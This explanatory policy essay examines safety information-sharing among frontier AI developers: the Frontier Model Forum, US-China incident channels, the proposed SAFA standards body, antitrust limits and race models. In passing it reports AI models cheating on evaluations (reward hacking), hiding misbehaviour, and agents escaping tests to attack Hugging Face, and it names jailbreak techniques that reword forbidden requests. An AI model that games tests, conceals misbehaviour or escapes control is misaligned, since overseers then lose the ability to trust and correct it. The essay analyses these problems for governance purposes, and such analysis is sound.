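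Frontier models change fast. One hacking exercise asks a model to break into practice systems and find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% on it in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). METR put Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Even the lowest estimate for Sol, about seven months later, was four times as long, although METR had revised its tasks in the meantime.

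The length of any model's lead is harder to measure. Sol never led under METR's standard method because Mythos was already ahead, but it would lead if the cheating counted as success. The pace of OpenAI's own models is a steadier measure. Less than ten weeks passed between METR's evaluation of Sol and OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical. By early December, three months later, testers were reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra.

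The 2025 exercise took up to 12 weeks from first tests to publication. By then, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1. A consortium that started testing Sol on the day of METR's report and worked at the same speed would have published about two weeks after the Astra announcement.

Safety results for an older model remain useful after its successor is released, because customers keep using the older model and some only get access to it then. CNA reported that on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of customers, it opened the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to everyone in its programme for advanced security work.

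Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, even if the model stays the same, because companies change the surrounding software and users change how they use the model. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Findings about a company's management and safety culture should last longer, because those change more slowly.

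METR's evaluation of Sol shows why the conditions matter. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, and it credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models used inside the company. Within three weeks, OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice while the attack was under way. METR's narrower claim, that OpenAI would probably detect something as serious as systematic power-seeking, may still be right. But anyone who took the evaluation to mean that OpenAI was watching its test runs closely would have been wrong.

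Shared tests should stay useful longer than shared results, which can go out of date when a new model is released. After the joint exercise, Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 and found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. Tests also become less useful over time, though more slowly. Dave and colleagues point out that scores become distorted once developers aim for them, and a model like Sol may find the answers. In their simulation of the AI market, keeping the questions private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few.

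### Failures that come back

The best reply to the argument from pace is that models keep failing in familiar ways. Sol cheated on METR's tasks in June 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's scorer worked. Around the start of December, the testing company Gray Swan was still finding the same habit, which researchers call reward hacking, in models from several developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying TechCrunch, gives some of the rates:

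| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A developer that had heard about cheating from a rival would have known to look for it in its own models. But it couldn't have assumed that they cheated at the same rate, since the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences in the table may mean little, because Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios. If a model tended to behave the same way each time it was given the same scenario, the test would effectively have only 25 trials, and even a perfect record would rule out only rates above about 11%.

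Other evidence suggests that lessons from one model may not apply to another. Researchers working with Anthropic gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflicted. The models often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. Two products that share a general weakness may therefore fail under quite different pressures.

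The jailbreaks in the 2025 exercise show both patterns. Old tricks, such as telling a model to act as a character without rules, had largely stopped working on Claude. A newer one, which asked how people had done something harmful in the past, consistently worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and sometimes on Claude, but mostly failed on o3. A shared list of jailbreaks would need constant updating, but the advice to test whether rewording a forbidden request gets it past the model is still useful.

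AI developers can therefore expect a description of a failure to last longer than a measurement of how often it happens. Even an improving measurement may be hard to interpret. In June, an OpenAI model had the highest cheating rate METR had detected, and by December an OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The tests were different, so the change isn't a precise measure of improvement, but it looks like good news. However, the scores sent to a consortium would look the same if models had learned to hide their misbehaviour. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean this, and that telling the difference would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

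## Sharing against Chinese model copying: cooperation within a geopolitical rivalry

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began warning each other about Chinese developers who, they say, were copying their models. Frontier AI developers rarely pool information through a standing arrangement, and these three compete for the same customers. Rivalry between the United States and China helped to bring the arrangement about, which counts against the claim that this rivalry rules out such pooling, although the arrangement has no Chinese members.

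### Six companies and three kinds of information

The warnings go through the Frontier Model Forum, which the three companies founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The founders gave the Forum the job of setting up secure ways to share information on AI risks, but the members signed an agreement to do so only in March 2025, after about a year of work on its scope and legal protections. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

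- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from
- threats, meaning attempts to get into a model without permission or manipulate it, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act without human direction

The agreement covers serious risks to national security and public safety, and only members may take part. The Forum had already tested the idea on findings its members were publishing anyway, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. Like the drug companies, it started with material that members lost little by revealing.

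Less than a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared information covered by the agreement. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", requests that could come from an honest researcher or someone planning an attack.

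The update includes neither the number of reports nor an example of a fix. ASIAS took about two years to produce its first fixes, so it may be too early to expect results from the Forum. But without a count, outsiders can't tell whether the six companies exchange findings every day or have swapped only a few files.

### Why rivals help each other against copying

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a "teacher" model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The American companies object to "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider copies a model in breach of its terms of service.

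This kind of copying can be hard for one company to spot. A copier that wants 600,000 answers could spread its questions over 100 accounts at each of three companies. Each account would then ask only 2,000 questions, as an ordinary business customer might. If one company works out that 100 of its accounts belong together and tells the others how it knew, they can look for the same pattern.

*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) reports that the companies want to detect and stop copying attempts and find out who is responsible. The article doesn't list the signs of copying that they share. These signs could include payment details, network addresses or unusual patterns of questions, which would fit the Forum's "threats" category.

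Helping a rival prevent copying makes commercial sense. A student model trained on Claude can take customers from OpenAI and Google as well as from Anthropic, particularly if its maker charges much less. And if only one company improves its defences, the copier can train on the other two companies' models instead.

A company also loses very little by admitting that somebody tried to copy its model. The attempt suggests that the model is worth copying, and the admission needn't reveal how the company trained it. A report that the company's own AI agents had escaped from a test would be much more embarrassing and might help someone sue the company.

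The companies also give a safety reason. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A foreign state could use the copy against the United States, and if its maker released it openly, criminals anywhere could use it too. The concern is real, but it applies to distillation by anyone, and the commercial motive alone would probably explain the cooperation.

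### What the companies have confirmed

Of the three companies, only OpenAI confirmed to the Hindustan Times that it was taking part. Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment, so the claim that Anthropic and Google were also taking part rests on unnamed people familiar with the matter. An unnamed person also supplied American officials' estimate that unauthorised distillation costs US developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Nobody has published the calculation behind this estimate, which would depend heavily on how many users of a cheap copy would otherwise have paid full price.

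Unnamed sources said that uncertainty about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, was restricting what the companies shared. This claim has better support than other parts of the story, because two months later Meserole publicly asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

The accusations against Chinese developers are also public, but that does not prove them. In February OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract results from American models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. The Hindustan Times notes that the American companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation. They could presumably count suspicious requests, but that count would not show how much distillation improved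 the Chinese models.

### Outsiders' attacks and members' own failures

Nearly everything the members are known to have shared concerns what other people do to their models, such as writing jailbreaks or sending questions for distillation. The guidance on dual-use prompts also deals with users who may have bad intentions.

Members who share jailbreaks that work on their own models are admitting a weakness in those models. But the public has come to expect jailbreaks, and the blame falls mostly on the user. None of the Forum's public examples describes a model that misbehaved without anyone trying to make it do so.

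The agreement would allow such reports, since Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* includes "model autonomy" among the capabilities of concern. Members may have exchanged them privately without outsiders knowing, but the events of July suggest that any such sharing was limited. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack. If the Forum had circulated accounts in May or June of agents escaping from tests, Anthropic would have had a reason to look earlier.

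The Hindustan Times compares sharing information about distillation to cybersecurity, where companies regularly swap data on attackers. This comparison fits the Forum better than the one with aviation, because companies that report someone else's attack need much less protection than pilots who report their own mistakes. The Forum therefore shows that frontier AI developers can run a confidential channel, but it is weak evidence that they would use one to report their own near misses.

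### Who is left outside

Meserole listed six Forum members in June 2026, all American. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and it hasn't publicly ruled out Chinese ones. But DeepSeek seems unlikely to join, because the other members would be using the same channel to discuss how to catch it copying their models, a conflict that WANO's founders didn't have.

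Anthropic has gone further and barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude, which also hinders safety testing. OpenAI tested Claude in 2025 through the ordinary developer API, but a Chinese company would now need special permission to run similar tests.

Export-control law also complicates sharing, because an American engineer who wants to warn a Chinese developer about a dangerous fault may have to ask a lawyer whether the explanation counts as restricted technology. Meserole asked for guidance on sharing within the industry, so even the Forum's members seem unsure where the limits are.

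Secrecy also limits which developers can use the Forum's work. The Forum wants to develop some tools and resources that it considers too sensitive to publish. Questions for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon could also help someone build one, so there is a good case for restricting them even without geopolitical rivalry. But developers outside the Forum may need those questions most, because they have had less help in making their models safe.

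China accounts for only part of the gap. SpaceXAI, the American company that makes Grok, was also missing from Meserole's list. A consortium that recruited every American developer could do much useful work before it needed any agreement with Beijing.

### Models that anyone can download

Most Chinese developers release their models as open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. This limits a consortium more than the lack of Chinese signatories does. If Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak from Google, it can change Claude for all its customers at once. A developer that has released its weights can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

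How much a shared fix reduces misuse depends on how easily people can switch to open models. Suppose 800 people try to get help with a cyberattack from members' models. A perfect fix would stop all 800 attempts, but if half of those people then downloaded an equally good open model, it would stop only 400. If the open model was much worse, most of the benefit would remain. The value of the pool depends partly on how far open models trail the members' best ones, and successful distillation would narrow that gap.

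Open release also makes publishing a warning riskier. Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. With an open model, some copies will always remain unfixed, so a detailed public warning stays useful to attackers.

But open weights also let a consortium's members download a Chinese model and run any test they like, without an agreement, a visit or the developer's cooperation. They can measure how often the model cheats or check whether it will help someone build a weapon. They would still not learn what happened during training or what users do with the model. When a developer is outside the consortium, this testing partly substitutes for its membership, and nuclear inspectors never had an equivalent.

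### A channel between the two governments

The best evidence that rivalry does not block safety sharing comes from the US and Chinese governments. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their regular trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

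After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it.

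Bessent later described it as a way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As described, it would go further than anything the Forum is known to have done, because each government would be reporting its own failures to its main rival.

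The channel could help keep a technical failure from being mistaken for a state attack. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had instead attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have suspected the American government. But EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could still make that mistake.

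Even a well-designed channel would have helped little in the first days after the July attack, because OpenAI had not yet noticed it and Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing. Without a federal duty to report, the government may also learn about the next attack from news reports.

Such alerts are incident reports rather than pooling, but Bessent's other hope for the dialogue is closer to what a consortium does. He said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought they might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder even this.

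### What China has said, and the November meeting

Chinese officials have spoken warmly about cooperation in general but said less about the details. Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Ambassador Xie Feng, at a dinner in New York, called for the two countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relations and manage their differences properly. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits, but its public summary did not mention testing before release, which Bessent had put on the American side's expected agenda.

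Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement was not in any written statement, which makes it hard to hold either side to it.

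Three days before the meeting, the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Bessent's department helped draft the latest restrictions. Bessent was therefore trying both to slow China's AI industry and to arrange for it to share safety information. The Chinese side kept talking to him anyway, so the two governments can evidently compete and discuss cooperation at the same time, at least while the talks require little of them.

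It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November, but this is the only report of that date, and it describes a plan. The Shenzhen summit doesn't seem to have counted as the session, because the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November when it published Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) five days after the summit. Abiri wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unknown whether the two countries have begun that discussion.

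The incident channel may be less advanced than the White House announcement implied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported in November that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, but that its scope and operation were still unclear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a key test would be whether the leaders' agreements turned into working arrangements. For the channel, that would require at least a list of reportable incidents and someone on each side to receive notifications.

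## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI: cooperation among very few firms

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write safety standards for the most capable AI models. With only three companies negotiating, agreement ought to be easier. But with so few members, an anonymous report is easy to trace, one company's refusal leaves a large gap, and outsiders may see any agreement as a cartel.

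### From Hassabis's proposal to a provisional name

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, proposed a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract first-rate engineers and pay for large-scale testing. Hassabis left that job in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

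The Trump administration was considering something similar, an independent regulator that would vet models with advice from industry, according to a 17 July Bloomberg report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article relaying The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government intervened further.

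On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they had been in talks for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

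That is still the best available account of SAFA's status. OpenAI has confirmed the talks, but the name and timetable come from unnamed people. As of early December, none of the three companies seems to have announced a launch, so reports that SAFA already exists look premature.

According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the authority (SAFA) is intended to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. According to 李, it would also spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The planners hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre already does some of this work, but some of the planners doubt that it has the resources.

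### A self-regulator with no regulator behind it

FINRA is a self-regulator only in a limited sense. American law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep trading with the public. SAFA would have no similar law behind it, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. A developer could presumably leave if a standard threatened to delay a profitable model.

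Meta doesn't want to join. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers already share some information, and it signed the White House accord in September. CNA reports that each company under the accord will aim to have an independent committee of its own board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Meta seems willing to share information and make promises, but not to let its competitors' organisation judge whether it has kept them.

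According to 李, SAFA's planners didn't expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. Any of them could come under its standards later if their models passed a capability threshold, which SAFA itself would set. Some people in the industry fear that this would make it harder for smaller companies to compete. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He says he accepts that AI needs guardrails, but questions who gets to write them.

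### Why small groups find it easier to cooperate

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because, when everyone will enjoy a benefit whether or not they contribute, each person is tempted to let others provide it. He argued that small groups resist this temptation better because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice if a member contributes nothing.

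Suppose a new test for misbehaving agents costs $10 million to develop and would save the industry $60 million. With four companies of equal size, each would save $15 million, so any one would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole test. With forty, each would save only $1.5 million, so none would develop the test alone, and at least seven would have to agree to split the cost for each of them to gain.

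In practice the companies differ in size. A developer with half the market would save $30 million and one with a twentieth would save $3 million, so the large one will probably pay and the small one will get the test for free. Olson thought this was common. If SAFA published its tests, Meta could use them without paying, but the three founders would still be better off than if nobody had written them.

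Restraint is harder to organise than information sharing. Olson pointed out that when firms agree to limit what they sell, any firm that stays out can take the customers they turn away. The agreement then needs nearly every firm to join, and the last one can demand favourable terms. A joint delay in releasing new models has this problem, unlike a shared collection of jailbreaks. Meta's refusal would therefore harm Hassabis's idea of slowing the industry more than a simple exchange of safety information.

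### What American antitrust law allows

The small number of firms also makes antitrust authorities suspicious, since four firms can fix a price more easily than forty. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

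Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* also finds that public-safety justifications do badly under the rule of reason. It presumes that some sharing of information about AI risks is already legal, but warns that an agreement to limit releases could look like a restraint on output, which courts may condemn outright.

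SAFA's planned work falls between these. Rivals often write technical standards together, but a standard can shut out a competitor. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with about 230 new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the court refused to exempt them from antitrust liability. A SAFA standard that open models could never meet might invite a similar lawsuit from a company like Cohere. Courts have given securities self-regulators considerable legal protection where the SEC supervises them, so SAFA also loses its best legal protection by going ahead without government oversight.

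Lehane told reporters that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. He said there was ample precedent for companies helping each other with safety, citing airlines. Claims Journal reports no further legal reasoning from him. He is probably right about sharing warnings and jailbreaks. But the airlines in CAST never agreed to fly less, so they are a weak precedent for an agreement to slow AI development.

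OpenAI's tone has also changed. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested for years that antitrust law was a barrier to working together on security. Google still wants a new law. Its head of government affairs welcomed a proposed antitrust exemption because it would give the industry "clear rules of the road", in a statement released by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

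Officials have offered encouragement but little legal assurance. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Just Security reports that the agencies have issued nothing comparable for AI, and in late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for its opinion of a plan, but the answer often takes months. Even a favourable opinion wouldn't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing.

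This uncertainty affects small decisions as well as large agreements. An engineer who finds a flaw that may affect a rival's model has to ask a company lawyer before contacting the rival, and the law isn't clear enough for quick approval. The Frontier Model Forum's members have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and its director testified that they hadn't discussed how to counter it. Companies can also use legal risk as an excuse, and the Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also hold them back. The article comes from people with an interest in the legal explanation, since they drafted an earlier proposal for an exemption and advised the sponsors of the current bill.

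### The bill that would permit a joint delay

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about serious AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of a model, provided they first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing of the risk and the planned restrictions.

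The risks covered by the bill include weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, copying by China and a few other countries, and AI that becomes harder to monitor or shut down. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count, because the agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but a report that a chatbot flatters its users probably wouldn't. A company that received information could use it only for security and would need internal controls to limit other uses.

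The exemption is narrow. A defendant would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. If three developers postponed their new models by two months and each saved $200 million in computing costs, a plaintiff would argue that the savings were the real reason. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop the delay if it was likely to increase overall risk, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

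The bill seems unlikely to pass soon. Bloomberg gave any AI proposal only a slim chance of passing before the end of 2026. Its article in Claims Journal cited an unnamed person who said the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. But two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year, which suggests that they no longer had it.

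### Hiding the source of a report among four members

Pooling by airlines relies on de-identification, which becomes much harder in a small group. Suppose a consortium removes the company's name from a report but keeps a few details that other members need. The model could browse the web, for example, and the failure happened during training. If each detail fits half of the members and the details are unrelated, the chance that a given innocent member matches all d of them is (½)ᵈ. With N members, the chance that the report fits nobody except its source is

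(1 − (½)ᵈ)ᴺ⁻¹

| Details in the report | Chance it fits only the source, 4 members | Chance it fits only the source, 40 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 42% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 82% | 8% |
| 6 | 95% | 54% |

Three details that are each true of one in two companies will usually be enough to identify the source of a report among four members, but are unlikely to be enough among forty. A reader who works for another member can rule out her own company, which raises the chance of identifying the source among four members from 67% to 77%. Real incidents also tend to include much rarer details. Readers would recognize OpenAI among any number of members from a report that several hundred agents left each other notes before breaking into a company that hosts AI models.

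Averaging does little to hide individual companies' figures when there are only a few companies. If four companies average five incidents, the total is 20, and a company that had two knows that the other three had 18 between them. If two of those three have published their own figures, it can work out the last one by subtraction. An average across forty companies would reveal far less, unless nearly all of them had published their figures.

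A consortium can remove more details from a report, but each removal makes the report less useful. It could also publish a year's reports together, though that delay would suit reports of pilots' mistakes better than reports of flaws in a model that its developer will replace in three months. Or it could share only the remedy, such as "check whether your agents can write to shared folders", and withhold the account of what prompted it.

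Three or four AI developers would probably do better to identify themselves to one another, as INPO's members do, than to keep reports anonymous, as NASA does. They would then need protection from rules on how members use the information, such as a ban on using it in advertising or passing it to the sales department. They would also need some assurance that regulators and plaintiffs couldn't simply demand the files.

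### When companies can see how close their rivals are

A less obvious danger of pooling may be that companies could learn from safety reports who is winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, mathematically models how such knowledge affects several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

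How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety. The third result comes from the threat of overtaking. If the leader took more care than Δ/e, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety just enough to pass. With μ = 4 and e = 1, these rules give the following chances of disaster:

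| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

The risk is lower with fewer teams in every row, which is a point in favour of a small industry. It also rises in both columns as teams know more, as Armstrong and his co-authors emphasised, but this doesn't hold for all parameter values. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 56% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when they know each other's.

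*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2022) explains why knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. It compares the same three states of knowledge, but doesn't assume that the best performer always wins. In a more decisive race, a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory by more, and such races are usually more dangerous. Companies that learn they are far apart can relax, while those that learn they are close have a reason to cut corners. When the race is highly decisive, making capabilities public may be more dangerous than keeping them private.

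Frontier developers often seem to be close in capability, which is the bad case in the race models. But those models describe a single race with one prize, whereas real companies release AI systems every few months and publish their scores. The companies already know roughly where they stand, so they would learn little more from a safety pool, except about unreleased systems.

These models also lack anyone to enforce a standard, which is SAFA's purpose. In the version with public capabilities and e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, so there is a 90% chance of disaster. If an authority made both teams keep to at least 0.7, the runner-up could no longer cut its safety to zero, so the leader could choose 0.8 without falling behind, and the risk would fall to 20%.

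If only the leader accepts the minimum, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.6. The risk would then be about 40%, still lower than with no standard, but the leader would lose the race and regret joining. A runner-up more than 0.7 behind couldn't win even by dropping all its precautions, so its refusal would do no harm. How much Meta's absence matters therefore depends on how close its models are to the best ones, at least while SAFA asks its members to give up speed.

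### Which safety findings reveal capability

A consortium doesn't have to share everything it knows about a model. Many useful safety findings reveal almost nothing about how capable the model is:

| Finding | What a rival learns |
|---|---|
| An agent got out of a test because somebody had left a network connection open | A mistake to avoid |
| Staff saw an alarm and let the test continue | A weakness in the company's procedures |
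| Rewording a forbidden request gets past the model's safeguards | A weakness to look for in its own model |
| A certain reward during training taught the model to cheat | Part of the company's training method |
| The model found unknown flaws in well-defended software without help | How good the model is at hacking |

Reports of the same kind of event can reveal different amounts about a developer's model. An agent that escapes because a system was left unsecured may be quite ordinary. But if an agent escapes by breaking several strong defences in a row, rivals learn from even a short account that its developer has a very capable model. Companies may therefore be least willing to describe the most alarming incidents, for commercial as well as legal reasons.

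A developer gives away little by sharing the results of a dangerous-capability test once the model is on sale, because rivals can then measure its abilities themselves. Before release, the same results may prompt competitors to move faster. Companies don't always guard this information closely. Almost four weeks before it began releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model. But OpenAI chose to disclose this, and a company might object to a consortium making that choice for it.

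A sensible rule would be to share fixes and mistakes immediately and hold back capability scores until release, unless the danger to others was urgent. Both race models assume that safety slows a company down. A fix that reduces that delay weakens the trade-off between safety and speed, so the models' results on the risks of information don't apply to it.

SAFA could also collect the scores itself and tell members only which dangers to test for. With so few members, even these requests would reveal something about a competitor's results. If three companies receive an unexpected request to check whether their models can take over a power grid, they will guess that the fourth company's model can. SAFA could make such guesses less reliable by sending requests on a fixed schedule and including some dangers that nobody has yet found in any model.
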